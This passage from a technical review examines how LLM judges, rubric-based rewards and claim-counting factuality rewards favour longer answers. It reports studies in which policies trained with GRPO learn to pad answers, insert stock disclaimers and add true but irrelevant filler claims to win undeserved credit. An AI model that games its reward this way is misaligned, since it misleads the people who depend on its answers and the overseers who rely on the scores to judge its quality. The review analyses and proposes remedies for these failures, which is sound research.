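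The result also depends on the judge. Llama 3 70B behaved like GPT-4, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B gave the pasted answers a significantly higher win rate.

Even if the argument is correct, it concerns the total amount of information, not its density. From the shortest band to the longest, words increase more than sixfold while entropy rises by a quarter, so entropy per word falls by 80%. The densest answers have by far the lowest win rate. Entropy per word is only a rough guide to density, since doubling the number of facts doesn't double this kind of entropy. But nothing in these results suggests that GPT-4 rewards density. It seems to favour answers with slightly more content even when they are much longer.

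### The same content in more words

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the effect of length more directly, with 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each and then an expanded version that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The averages were 64 and 178 words. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and a tie was the correct verdict. The score is

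bias = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share of verdicts for the shorter answer

A judge that always chooses the longer answer scores +1, and one that always chooses the shorter answer scores −1. A score of 0 can mean that every verdict was a tie or that the judge chose longer and shorter answers equally often. With 50 pairs, a score of +0.44 means the longer answer won 22 more times than the shorter one, for example by 36 to 14.

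Soumik added 25 pairs in which the longer answer also has more content. Each pair contains a thorough answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The thorough answers average 485 words. The last column of the table shows how often the judge chose the thorough answer.

| Judge | Expansion bias, simple prompt | Expansion bias, step-by-step reasoning | Expansion bias, reasoning and rubric | Complete answer chosen, simple prompt |
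|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference. (One of the paper's headline claims says that all five models prefer conciseness, but this table contradicts it.)

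The truncated pairs alone can't separate length from content, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every one right. Comparing them with the expanded pairs helps, because the longer answer is about 2.7 times as long as the shorter one in both sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer every time when the shorter one had lost content, but much less consistently when it hadn't. So even the judges that favoured padding seem to respond to content as well. The cut answers may also have looked unfinished, which would make them easier to reject.

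With only 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.27 if a judge never declared a tie, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance and even Flash's +0.24 is borderline. The pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of them the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever answer was longer, but in those cases the longer answer is the original rather than a padded copy of the shorter one.

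The middle columns suggest that a more elaborate prompt may not fix the problem. The rubric covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but not conciseness. With reasoning and the rubric combined, four of the five judges moved towards the longer answer. The rubric can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o moved almost as far with step-by-step reasoning alone. Perhaps, when a judge must write a justification, it is easier to praise an elaborate answer as thorough than to explain why a short one is enough.

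### Padding a better or a worse answer

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning had the opposite effect. They took pairs of answers in which one was verifiably better, had another model lengthen the worse answer with redundant text, and checked whether the judge's verdict stayed the same. The judge was Qwen 3 4B, a small open model that can either answer at once or write out its reasoning first.

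With padding added, 73.9% of verdicts stayed the same without thinking, compared with 83.5% with thinking. Padding changed more verdicts than any other cue in the study, such as swapping the answers or claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them. The effect was largest on a set of deliberately difficult chat questions, where 59.5% of verdicts stayed the same without thinking and 71.9% with it.

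The two studies may disagree because Soumik's pairs contain no mistakes, while the other study's pairs include a wrong answer. When one answer is wrong, reasoning can uncover the mistake, and padding then matters less. When there is no mistake to find, more reasoning mainly leads the judge to say more about detail and completeness.

Some of the changed verdicts in Jayarao and colleagues' test may also be noise, since the judge's output is partly random and can change when the same prompt is repeated. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) account for this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by sending each original prompt twice and counting only the changes that padding causes beyond those that repetition causes.

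They also padded the better answer in a separate test. A judge's dislike of padding shows only in this test, because when the worse answer is padded, the judge keeps choosing the better one and looks unbiased.

The 500 pairs came from mathematics and science questions. Both answers in each pair were correct, but one was less clear. GPT-4 Turbo then padded an answer with relevant but redundant sentences. In one example, it expanded a 41-word solution about the price of a pen to 79 words by adding phrases such as "interestingly enough" and repeating the final subtraction. The judges were instructed to ignore length.

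GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding. All five judges from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) penalised it, strongly enough to abandon the better answer in at least 5% of cases beyond chance. The study calls this a bias because the judges had to ignore length. But the padding also makes an answer less clear, and the judges were supposed to value helpfulness and relevance, so some of the penalty may be deserved. The newer reward models that ranked wrong solutions above verbose correct ones had a similar tendency, with a worse result.

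Results like these depend heavily on how the researchers make the longer answer. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a program copies some of the answer's sentences to the end, so the longer version is always worse. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gives judges that read both images and text wordier answers with the same meaning, and finds that wordiness biases them more than the order of the answers does. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, with every score below 0.011. It used one comparison prompt and one fixed definition of the length difference, and it warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere.

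### Informative answers that are wrong

If judges reward content, they also need to check it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that they often don't when the answer concerns an image. In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly explained that the name isn't visible in the picture. The other gave a name and said it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the picture doesn't show one.

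Zou and colleagues call this *informativeness bias*. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o decided which was more informative, based on helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, without seeing the image. The researchers then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer or the less informative one, and defined

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one

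As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59 points. The bias was 41 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53 for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B.

The problem is hard to see in ordinary test data because people usually prefer the more informative answer. They preferred the less informative one in only 32% of the pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy was 26.3% on those pairs and 85.3% on the rest, or about 66% overall. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68%. When the researchers removed pairs until the two groups were the same size, the accuracy of the judges they tested fell to around 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

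Length explains only part of this bias. When Zou and colleagues repeated the measurement on pairs of nearly equal length, the bias fell from 59 points to 45 in GPT-4o, from 53 to 40 in Llama and from 41 to 34 in Gemini. Equalising length removed at most a quarter of the bias in these three judges, but almost 40% in LLaVA 1.6 34B, a weaker model.

GPT-4o supplied the labels for informativeness, so its 59 points partly reflect agreement between its own verdicts with and without the image. The pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer may also be harder, because the judge has to spot an error in the picture. But a judge that merely found those pairs difficult would get about half of them right, and 26.3% is far below that.

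The researchers also tried a remedy in which the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into a single reference, and compares each answer with it before choosing. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult group from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still less than half, and on the other group from 85.3% to 90.1%. It also reduced the judge's length bias, although none of its steps refers to length.

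### Content, repetition and the human baseline

In capable judges, a preference for more content probably accounts for most apparent length bias. GPT-4 rejected answers that had been tripled in length without added content, and it preferred detailed answers about as much as people did. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), judges chose the deeper or broader answer about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for the more verbose one. These figures are correlations, and verbose answers are often also deep, but the figures are consistent with the controlled tests.

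Some of this preference goes beyond what people want. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, measures how much more often a judge favours the longer answer than people do. The excess averaged 4.7 points, but was 11.3 for GPT-4o-mini and slightly negative for two small models. People sometimes had a very strong preference for longer answers too, and in Hindi they chose the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. A judge could therefore favour longer answers most of the time and still match human annotators, whose preference might itself be worth questioning.

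Failing to notice repetition is a separate fault, and it varies much more between judges. It is clearest in older or smaller models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Soumik's results suggest that some stronger models from 2024 and 2025 also missed repetition when the padding was fluent elaboration. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested noticed redundant padding and sometimes penalised it too much, at least on mathematics and science questions with short answers.

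A policy trained against one of these newer judges would probably gain little by repeating itself. Adding another relevant-sounding fact could still raise its score, even if the reader has no use for it, and so could adding a false one if the judge doesn't check it.

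## Rubrics that list points to cover

Someone who asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common partial dislocation, needs an answer of about two sentences: "It is most common between 1 and 4 years of age. The peak is 2 to 3 years." *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a training rubric for this question with 16 criteria, of which those two sentences meet about five. The rest require, among other things, the wider age range at risk, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice.

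Two of the criteria favour brevity. One requires a brief, direct statement of the age range, for example in the first sentence, and the other rules out unrelated details about treatment or diagnosis. But a long answer can open with the age range and leave out those details, so it can meet all 16 criteria. If the criteria were weighted equally, the long answer would score 1 and the short one 0.31.

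The same thing happens whenever most of the criteria are presence-based. On average, a new passage changes the reward by

(Σ wₖaₖ − Σ vⱼbⱼ) / W

Here aₖ is the probability that the passage meets the unmet presence-based criterion k, which has weight wₖ, and bⱼ is the probability that it breaks the absence-based criterion j, which has weight vⱼ. W is the total weight. The formula doesn't include the number of words, so a passage of any length is worth adding if the first sum is larger than the second.

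Each criterion is also judged as either met or not met. An answer with one false statement already fails the criterion "contains no incorrect statements", so a second false statement does not lower the score further.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical and other rubrics, notes that the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. With equal weights, a reminder to stay hydrated adds as much to the score as the right decision about whether a patient needs emergency care. A small model can nearly always produce the reminder but often gets the decision wrong, so adding reminders is the easier way to raise its score.

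### How rubric scores respond to added text

Judges with a rubric seem to reward longer answers only because they cover more points. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six judges, with median rank correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But when the study compared two models with different writing styles, the one that averaged about 230 characters per answer had a mean score of 0.875, and the one that averaged about 520 had a mean score of 0.868.

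Asking a model for more detail usually makes its answer cover more of the listed points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other, and both models' scores rose with it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found a weaker link between length and score in long research reports, with correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28 for two commercial research agents.

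*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive more directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and rescoring them. The reward was the usual weighted sum, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant, correct material that no criterion requires | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
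| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

If the two effects add up, an answer that lost its most important advice but added the name of one listed item would score about 6 points higher. The figure for extra material is surprising, because an answer can earn points only by meeting the criteria. Either some of that material overlapped with the criteria or the judge matched it to them generously.

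The same addition raised scores by 18.9 points in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. Naming an item had no detectable effect in science, where many criteria require a derivation or a calculated value. So a rubric can be strict enough to give little or no credit for just naming an item and still reward extra text.

### Training a policy on these rubrics

In a paper Scale AI published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains on such rewards. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it with GRPO for five passes through the data, sampling 16 answers per prompt and capping each at 2,000 tokens.

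The medical data had 12,519 training prompts and the science data had 19,806, with separate prompts for testing. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated automatically from reference answers. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow also comes from RubricHub.

In each domain, the researchers trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference was a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used in training. On individual criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time in medicine and 75.8% in science. The strong judge agreed 92.1% of the time in both domains.

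Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met and measured undeserved credit as the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The two most common mistakes were accepting one half of a two-part requirement and accepting text that was merely on the right topic.

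Answers also grew more under the weak judge. In medicine they became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times under the strong judge, and in science 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.6. GRPO itself may have contributed to the growth in all four runs, but it can't easily explain the difference between judges. A judge that accepts a passing mention gives credit for more of the added text, which is consistent with the greater growth under the weak judge.

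### The medical run with the strong judge

The strong-judge medical run is the most informative because errors by the training judge explain less of the result. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts by what each one checks. Criteria that check for the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that check for the absence of something carried 8.6%, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

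The last column of the table multiplies each category's weight by its change, to show how much it added to the total score.

| What the criterion checks | Weight | Met before training | Met after training | Points added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
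| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Something to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Safety disclaimers improved the most, perhaps because one stock sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical question. But nearly half of the total gain came from specific statements, such as how plasma volume changes in pregnancy, so the policy also learned to include more of the facts that the rubrics list.

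These figures allow a rough estimate of the incentive at the start of training. Out of 100 points of weight, the untrained model's answers could still gain about 65 presence-based points and lose only about 4 absence-based points. On average, adding text would raise the score unless it was about 15 times as likely to lose a given absence-based point as to gain a given presence-based one. This slightly overstates the imbalance, since extra text can break some of the style criteria, such as one for plain language. If all of the style criteria are counted as points that extra text can only lose, the ratio is still nearly 6 to 1.

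Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The panel models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The panel without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the changes on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote.

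| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three panel models independently preferred the original model overall, on 68% to 73% of prompts. Training with a stronger judge reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. In ratings by GPT-5.4, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

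On HealthBench, the same policy's answers grew only from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, and the original model on 57% when it judged without it. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. That balance may help explain the judges' verdicts with the rubric, but it can't explain why the answers grew less, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics. The questions probably account for the difference in growth. Showing that balance limits length would require training on more balanced rubrics.

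### More claims, but perhaps not denser answers

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the trained model's answers as longer and "claim-denser", but their analysis doesn't show that the answers became denser. They extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training and found that the total number of claims and the number of incorrect claims both rose. They don't report claims per word. The answers became 2.8 times as long, so density increased only if the number of claims grew by more than a factor of 2.8.

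The ratings suggest that density fell. Conciseness, which the judges rated partly by information density, declined by far the most. These ratings don't directly measure claims per word, since a judge might also call an answer padded because its claims are irrelevant. But there is no good evidence here that rubrics listing points make text denser.

The fall in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the rating depends on the number of errors rather than the error rate. One or two incorrect claims correspond to a rating of 5, three or four to a 3, and five or more to a 1. At the same error rate of one claim in ten, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and gets a 5, while an answer with 50 claims contains five errors and gets a 1.

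Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of +0.204), but the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.008). Five errors may well be worse for a patient than two, but these correlations give no sign that covering more points made each claim less accurate.

### Reasons for doubt about the cause

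The paper's main evidence that the rubrics made answers longer is a set of correlations. The researchers compared only answers to the same prompt by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score over the eight points in training. Length correlated at +0.525 with the share of presence-based criteria met and at −0.005 with the share of absence-based criteria met.

Training could produce this contrast. Length and presence-based scores both rose during the run, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Absence-based scores hardly moved, so they were less likely to correlate with length. Comparing several answers from the same stage of training would better show whether the shared rise explains the correlation.

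Mahmoud and colleagues partly acknowledge other limits. They call the evidence correlational, and they trained only one policy per setting, so some of the differences between runs could be chance. They suggest reweighting and extra negative criteria as next steps, but they didn't train with different weights. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) instead proposes an objective based on precision.

No people rated the trained model's answers. The researchers did check the panel against medical and science experts, and its agreement with them was in the range that human graders reach with each other. But that check used answers from older models and tested judgments on individual criteria, not choices between two whole answers.

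The instructions for judging without a rubric also weren't neutral. Besides defining conciseness as density, they told judges to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, fully accurate one. That may be good advice for medicine, but the fault it describes is typical of the trained model. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested also penalised redundant padding, even when told to ignore length. The 78.4% therefore reflects a particular standard of quality, and judges with different instructions might have given a different figure.

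### A test with three runs per setting

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats much of the experiment with a different policy, Qwen3-4B, and trains each version three times. Medical answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. HealthBench's ordinary score, which measures coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a set of physician-agreed criteria, not used in training, that check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular user.

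One test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires advice on emergency care to be clear and not so wordy that it distracts the reader from seeking help.

Two judges without a rubric compared the trained and untrained models. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 65.7% of the time in medicine but 1.2% of the time in science, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 93.6% of the time in medicine and 90.3% in science. Both judges read the same answers, and they apparently disagreed about whether greater completeness was worth the extra length. Neither judge's verdicts can show whether the science answers got better or worse.

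The study then changed one thing at a time in the medical setting. In the grouped version, the criteria kept their exact wording, but an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in that group. In the single-score version, the judge read the full list and gave one overall rating.

| Training setup | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
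| Untrained model | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Grouped criteria | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Single overall score | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Replacing the sum with one overall score recovered roughly a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, so adding up separate points was part of the problem. But the answers became only about 10% shorter, which means most of the growth in length doesn't depend on the sum. The judge is still given a long list of desired points, and an answer that covers more of them will tend to score higher.

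Halving the length limit made the answers much shorter but barely improved them on the physicians' criteria. The study concludes that length isn't the cause of the decline, which goes a little too far because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The strong penalty for drifting produced answers of nearly the original length and quality, but it removed most of the gain in coverage. At least in this setting, no version of the training gained much coverage while keeping answers short.

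Writing was an exception. Both judges preferred the trained policy almost every time, and its score for appropriateness rose by 16 points on a separate set of general criteria. The study doesn't establish why, but perhaps people who ask for a story or an article are more likely to want the extra material.

Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a health model's answers shrank from an average of 683 tokens to 364 after training, and to 425 when people wrote the rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with detailed instructions and about seven expert-checked criteria each, and the model's answers shrank from 1,097 tokens to 733.

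These studies differ from Mahmoud and colleagues' in several ways, so the reason isn't clear. The number of criteria may matter, since the medical rubrics in RubricHub average about 30. The starting length may also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy began with answers of roughly 450 tokens, which left more room to add listed points, whereas a model that already writes 1,000 tokens may gain more from following instructions precisely. In either case, the incentive depends on which criteria remain unmet, and a rubric full of points to cover doesn't guarantee longer answers.

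### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout (Yang et al., August 2026) is meant to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, it ignores a random 30–50% of a rubric's criteria but always keeps at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion should then earn nothing whenever that criterion is dropped. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and testing uses the full rubric.

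Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub. GPT-4o-mini scored answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. In the largest medical run without dropout, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak.

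Dropping about half of the criteria didn't raise the peak score in medicine much, but it slowed the decline. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge gave the largest model an average score in medicine of 30.1% with criteria dropped and 28.2% with all of them kept. In science, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%. Nearly every setting had only one run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

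Yang and colleagues don't report answer lengths for the dropout runs, so it is unknown whether dropout changed them. They report that, late in training without dropout, every science answer reached the length limit and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. The dropout policies' wording stayed more varied, but varied answers can also be long.

The method's math gives some reason to expect little direct effect on length. Before GRPO rescales the scores, dropping a random half of the criteria halves each answer's average lead over the others but doesn't change which answer leads on average. Suppose one answer outscores a third answer on a single criterion worth 6 points, and another outscores it on six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 3 points on average. The first answer's lead disappears half of the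 time, but the second's disappears only one time in 64. An answer that is longer because it covers many more points resembles the second, so dropout does little to discourage it.

A variant called block dropout removes criteria with similar meanings together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same trick. With about half of the criteria dropped, it raised the stronger judge's late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both domains and all three model sizes. But it wouldn't help the two-sentence answer about nursemaid's elbow. The method sorts that rubric's 16 criteria into five blocks, and four of them include something the answer leaves out. The fifth block holds only the two criteria that favour brevity. Since at least three criteria must remain, every draw includes a block that rewards a longer answer.

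## Rewards that count true claims

Many open questions have no rubric, so researchers count the claims in an answer and check how many are true. This method works for any factual question, but a true claim can earn the same credit whether or not it is useful to the reader.

### From claims to a score

A language model first splits the answer into claims. A search engine then looks for evidence on each one, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports it. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

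precision = S / T

recall = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ideally, recall would be the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes. Nobody knows how many relevant facts there are, so a fixed target K stands in for that number. *VERISCORE* (2024), a widely used metric of this kind, sets K to the median number of claims that models make on a set of questions.

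The table uses K = 20. Its first row is the two-sentence answer about nursemaid's elbow, which makes two true claims. The last row is the 25-claim answer plus ten statements that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as "The elbow is a joint." The final column is a variant of precision that one of the rewards below uses.

| Answer | True claims (S) | All claims (T) | Precision | Recall | F1@20 | S/(1+T) |
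|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Short | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Medium | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Long | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Medium plus ten easy truths | 30 | 35 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The two-sentence answer ranks first by precision and last by F1@20. Recall reaches its maximum at 20 true claims, so doubling the medium answer's length at the same precision doesn't raise F1@20. But the last row shows that padding can still raise the score, because easy true claims beyond the 20th increase precision even though they can't increase recall.

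While recall is below 1, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(K + T). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current F1@K. For the short answer, that threshold is 27%, so a claim that is probably false can still be worth adding. Once recall reaches 1, a new claim's chance of being true must exceed roughly the current precision to raise the expected score.

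Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) saw something like this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* when they retrained a small model with FactAlign, which treats an answer as desirable if its F1@100 beats the model's average. That average was 0.428 before training, so a claim with about a 21% chance of being true was worth adding. After three rounds, answers shrank from 705 to 593 words, while claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell to 0.401.

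This is a rare direct measurement of claims per word, and the answers were both denser and less accurate. However, the run left out some of the general training data that FactAlign's developers used. Their released model made about as many claims as its starting model (45 compared with 46), with 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones.

The choice of K also strongly affects scores. For biographies, Amatya and colleagues got K = 29 from one model's answers, and K = 5 from a pool that included five versions of a model that gives one-word answers. The same answers from the untrained model scored 0.331 with K = 29 and 0.442 with K = 5. How complete an answer looks therefore depends on how much the comparison models write.

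### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, whose first version appeared in 2025, designed a reward to prevent both very short answers and irrelevant ones. For an answer in the required format, it is

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further true claim worth less than the one before. In the third term, w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this the relevance term, although the judge also considers general quality. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

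They included relevance because of what they saw in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. That answer is precise and detailed but contains almost nothing about him.

The precision term alone encourages such answers. An answer with 8 true claims out of 10 gets 8/11, or 0.727, and adding five true but irrelevant claims raises this to 13/16, or 0.813. As Amatya and colleagues point out, S/(1 + T) equals precision multiplied by T/(1 + T), which rises with the number of claims. A fully true answer gets 0.5 if it has one claim and 0.91 if it has ten. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value whenever the claim's chance of being true exceeds the term's current value.

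The relevance term can outweigh that gain only if the gain is small. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so losing the comparison with the starting model lowers the reward by 0.1. The five irrelevant claims add 0.085 to the precision term, which is too little to offset a certain loss but enough to offset a moderately higher risk of losing. Ten such claims add 0.130, which more than offsets even a certain loss.

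The incentive to add easy true claims is strongest when the model has little accurate information about the subject. If only one of its four claims is true, the precision term is 0.2. Adding twenty easy true claims about something else would raise it to 0.84, and the relevance term is far too small to offset that increase.

### What happened when terms were removed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, first on examples of factual reasoning and then with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 synthetic questions. They used the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by answer length or standard deviation, so neither division can explain changes in the number of claims.

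The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. GPT-4o judged the win rates against the starting model.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
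| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision term alone, answers contained more true claims and less than half as many unsupported ones, but GPT-4o usually chose the starting model's answers over them. Adding the detail term increased the number of true claims further and lowered the win rate against the starting model again.

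A likely explanation is that the extra claims were much easier to get right. Answers in the third row have 8.3 more true claims than those in the second, but only 0.4 more unsupported ones. At the second row's error rate, there would have been about 2.8 more. When the researchers looked at the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

Adding the relevance term to precision largely fixed this. It raised the win rate by 11 points and reduced the number of true claims by only one per answer. The researchers' main model uses precision and relevance but no detail term. When detail had a large weight, the win rate fell below 50% again, even with the relevance term.

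The main model's answers contain fewer claims in total than the starting model's, about 40 compared with 46, because unsupported claims fell by more than true ones rose. The researchers don't compare the two models' claims per word, so the table doesn't show whether the answers became denser. No people checked the results. VeriScore counted the claims in both training and testing, though it used different models to extract and check them in each.

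### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a comparison of five methods for making models more factual, all applied to the same Llama model. They call the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues FactGRPO. They used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and they call true but irrelevant claims filler claims.

Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and answers with more of them had a higher average reward. For Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the policy's answer contained a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do and the names of some famous ones. The precision term for that answer was 0.93. For a humorist called Shaolin, the policy wrote about the Shaolin Temple in China, and the precision term was 0.84. Both examples come from a first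 run without the relevance term, but a second run with the full reward produced similar behavior.

These results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that it taught the policy to write filler, because the table shows that the untrained model writes filler too. The figures for the methods that give long answers range from 36% to about 46%. Alpaca-Fact is a set of factual instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

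| Questions and model | All claims | True claims | True and relevant claims | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Biographies, FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| Alpaca-Fact, untrained | 29.4 | 19.9 | 15.9 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
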